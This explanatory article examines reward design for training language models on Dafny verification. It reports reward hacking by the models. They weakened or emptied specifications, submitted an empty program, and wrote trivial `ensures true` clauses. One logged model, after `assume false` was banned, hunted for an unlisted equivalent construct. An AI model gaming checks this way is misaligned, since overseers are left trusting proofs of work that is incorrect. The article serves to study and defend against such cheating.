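The formula printed in the paper withholds the bonus only for unsound constructs, so a model could change the specification and still receive it. According to the logs, the actual program also withholds the bonus when the specification is changed. In one run the model submitted an essentially empty program, and Dafny reported success because there was nothing to disprove. The submission met 40 per cent of the obligations by weight and scored −0.6, but would have scored 1.4 under the printed formula.

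The environment also counts the proof obligations before the model starts, so padding the proof with the trivial invariant `true` earns nothing. When the model writes only the proof, the environment takes statements from a reference proof and tests whether the model's annotations are strong enough to prove them. It inserts these statements as assertions rather than loop invariants. The checker may assume an invariant at the start of each iteration when proving that it holds at the end, so an inserted invariant would help prove itself. When Ma and colleagues tested deliberately empty proofs, most of the statements inserted as invariants passed. Inserting them as assertions cut the pass rate by about two-thirds.

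DafnyBench is a collection of human-written Dafny programs. A 35-billion-parameter model could write and prove 66.1 per cent of new DafnyBench programs before training and 93.5 per cent afterwards. Training with an all-or-nothing reward reached only 71.0 per cent. When the model had to write only the proof, the two rewards gave nearly equal results, at 76.7 and 75.2 per cent.

Before training, between 10 and 45 per cent of submissions on DafnyBench failed the audit, depending on the model's size. After training, the largest model's failure rate was almost zero. As with the Qwen team's monitor, these figures leave out any trick the audit cannot recognise. Both runs in the comparison with the all-or-nothing reward used the audit, so the comparison does not show how much cheating the audit prevented.

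### Looking for a form that the ban did not name

One logged run from an evaluation early in training shows the weakness of banning particular constructs. The task included a method `q` that takes two numbers at least 3 apart and must return a whole number whose square lies strictly between them. No such number exists for 4 and 8. The model worked this out, put `assume false` in the method and added a comment about the limitation. Dafny reported success, but the audit rejected the submission and it scored −3.

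In the next turn, the model listed the forbidden forms as it understood them: `assume false`, `admit`, `sorry` and `:- assume`. It reasoned that "regular `assume` might be allowed" and drafted a version that assumed the postcondition directly, though it noted that this is generally considered unsound. It reached its length limit before submitting anything. The draft would probably have failed anyway, because the audit covers unchecked assumptions in general and the draft's loop had no valid proof that it ends. Still, the ban on particular phrases had led the model to look for an equivalent one.

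Comparing the specification with the original is safer than searching for unsound constructs, because any change to the specification's content fails. The search can catch only the constructs on its list, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. A stricter rule would list what the model may add, such as invariants, assertions and calls to proved lemmas, and reject everything else. The audit already works this way when the model writes only the proof. The rule is harder to apply when the model also writes the program, since ordinary code can take many forms.

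Even banning every unsound construct would not catch a false statement inside a specification. The same task has a second method, `strange`, whose postcondition is that 1 equals 2. The model implemented it without any forbidden construct, by calling `q` with 4 and 8. When Dafny verifies a method that calls another, it relies only on the called method's specification. The postcondition of `q` describes a number that cannot exist, and 1 = 2 follows from that.

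This exercise contains a deliberate contradiction, written to illustrate the problem, but it ended up in a benchmark. Ma and colleagues removed seven DafnyBench programs that still contained unsound constructs, yet this one remained. No answer can fully verify without cheating, so if such a task appeared in training, a cheat that got past the audit would earn the highest reward in its group.

### Rewarding stronger specifications

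Empty specifications are a greater danger when the model writes the specification itself. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) gave models finished Dafny programs and trained them to add specifications and proofs. When the reward covered only syntax and verification, the verification rate rose but the specifications got weaker. The model left out clauses it could not prove and wrote trivial ones that always pass.

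Yan and colleagues therefore added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference, which Anthropic's Claude had written. Dafny has to prove two implications:

```
reference precondition  ⇒  generated precondition
reference precondition  ⇒  (generated postcondition ⇒ reference postcondition)
```

The generated specification must allow every input that the reference allows and guarantee at least as much about the output as the reference does.

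Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, measure strength with tests instead. Their method runs the program on chosen inputs, and a language model proposes wrong outputs for the same inputs. A good specification should reject these pairs. The reward is:

```
0.05 if the answer contains Dafny code
+ 0.15 if it compiles
+ 0.30 if it verifies
+ 0.50 × (wrong outputs rejected / all wrong outputs)
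```

Each stage counts only if the previous one succeeds. For example, a program might implement the full leap-year rule while the reference says only that every leap year is divisible by 4. The wrong outputs are True for 2023, False for 2024 and True for 1900.

| Generated specification | Verifies | First implication | Second implication | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ensures true` | yes | holds | fails | 0 of 3 |
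| full rule, but `requires false` | yes | fails | holds | 0 of 3 |
| `ensures false` | no | holds | holds | 3 of 3 |
| same as the reference | yes | holds | holds | 1 of 3 |
| full rule | yes | holds | holds | 3 of 3 |

Re:Form's reward excludes the first three but gives the last two the same score, so a weak reference removes the incentive to do better. SpecRL's reward gives the last two 0.67 and 1, respectively.

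Huang and colleagues show the same effect in a method that searches a list for an item. The dataset's reference specification requires a match to exist if the method reports one, but places no condition on a report of no match. It rejects only two of eight wrong outputs. A model trained with a reward like Re:Form's wrote a specification that added a condition for the first item in the list and rejected five. The SpecRL model's specification covered the whole list and rejected all eight.

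SpecRL also gives 0 to any answer that contains an assumption or an empty clause such as `ensures true`. Without this rule, `ensures true` would earn 0.50, more than the 0.20 for a meaningful specification that fails to verify. But a model could write the equally empty `ensures leap || !leap` or omit the postcondition, and either would still earn 0.50 if the rule missed it. The wrong outputs give better protection, because a specification that excludes nothing gets none of the last 0.50, however the model writes it.

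Yan and colleagues tested their models on 300 programs made of several interacting functions. The 14-billion-parameter model had a first-attempt verification rate of 14.0 per cent after reinforcement learning, compared with 8.3 per cent after fine-tuning alone. The share of specifications at least as strong as the reference rose from 4.7 to 7.7 per cent.

Huang and colleagues compared both rewards on 232 programs from the same benchmark, using a 7-billion-parameter model and eight attempts per program:

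| Training | Programs verified | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| fine-tuning only | 11.2% | 21.4% |
| with a reward like Re:Form's | 14.2% | 20.0% |
| with SpecRL | 16.8% | 27.0% |

SpecRL verified six more programs than the reference-based reward. Stronger specifications can help verification because a caller's proof depends on the specifications of the methods it calls. Even with SpecRL, more than four-fifths of the programs remained unverified. The last column must include specifications that failed to verify, since it is higher than the share of programs verified.

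Verification guards against specifications that are too strict, and testing against wrong outputs guards against ones that are too loose. The extreme case of a strict specification is `ensures false`, which rejects every output, right or wrong. When Huang and colleagues removed the verification stage for a smaller model, the share of wrong outputs rejected at the first attempt rose from 22.2 to 29.4 per cent, but fewer programs verified than before reinforcement learning.

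Building 58,256 of these tests cost about $250, but computing the rewards took nearly half the time of each training step, mostly because of calls to Dafny.

### What moves into the specification

If a specification is complete and the model cannot change it, a proof covers every input, including those that no test checks. Hard-coding the expected outputs no longer works, and hidden tests are unnecessary for the behaviour that the specification covers. The remaining risk is that the specification leaves something out. For example, if the postcondition of a sorting function requires only that the result be in order, the function can always return an empty list. The checker will accept it for every input, and a search for unsound constructs will find nothing wrong.

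A specification derived from a program can also preserve the program's mistakes. If `is_leap` checks only divisibility by 4, SpecRL treats its answer for 1900 as correct. A specification that states the faulty rule exactly would earn the full reward, while one that states the real rule would fail to verify and earn 0.20. In a small study of six common Python bugs translated into Dafny, Yan and colleagues' model exposed three by writing specifications that Dafny could not prove. Such specifications are useful to a programmer, but a reward for verification discourages them.

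The proof may also concern a different program from the one people will run. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues asked their model to fix issues in real Python projects, submitting for each issue a patch and a separate small program, with a proof, that captured the required behaviour. The proof checker checked only the small program, so the projects' hidden tests graded the patch. In the last evaluation, the checker accepted 87.2 per cent of the small programs, but only 72.5 per cent of the patches passed their tests. So for at least 16 of the 109 issues, the model proved its small program correct but submitted a patch that failed.
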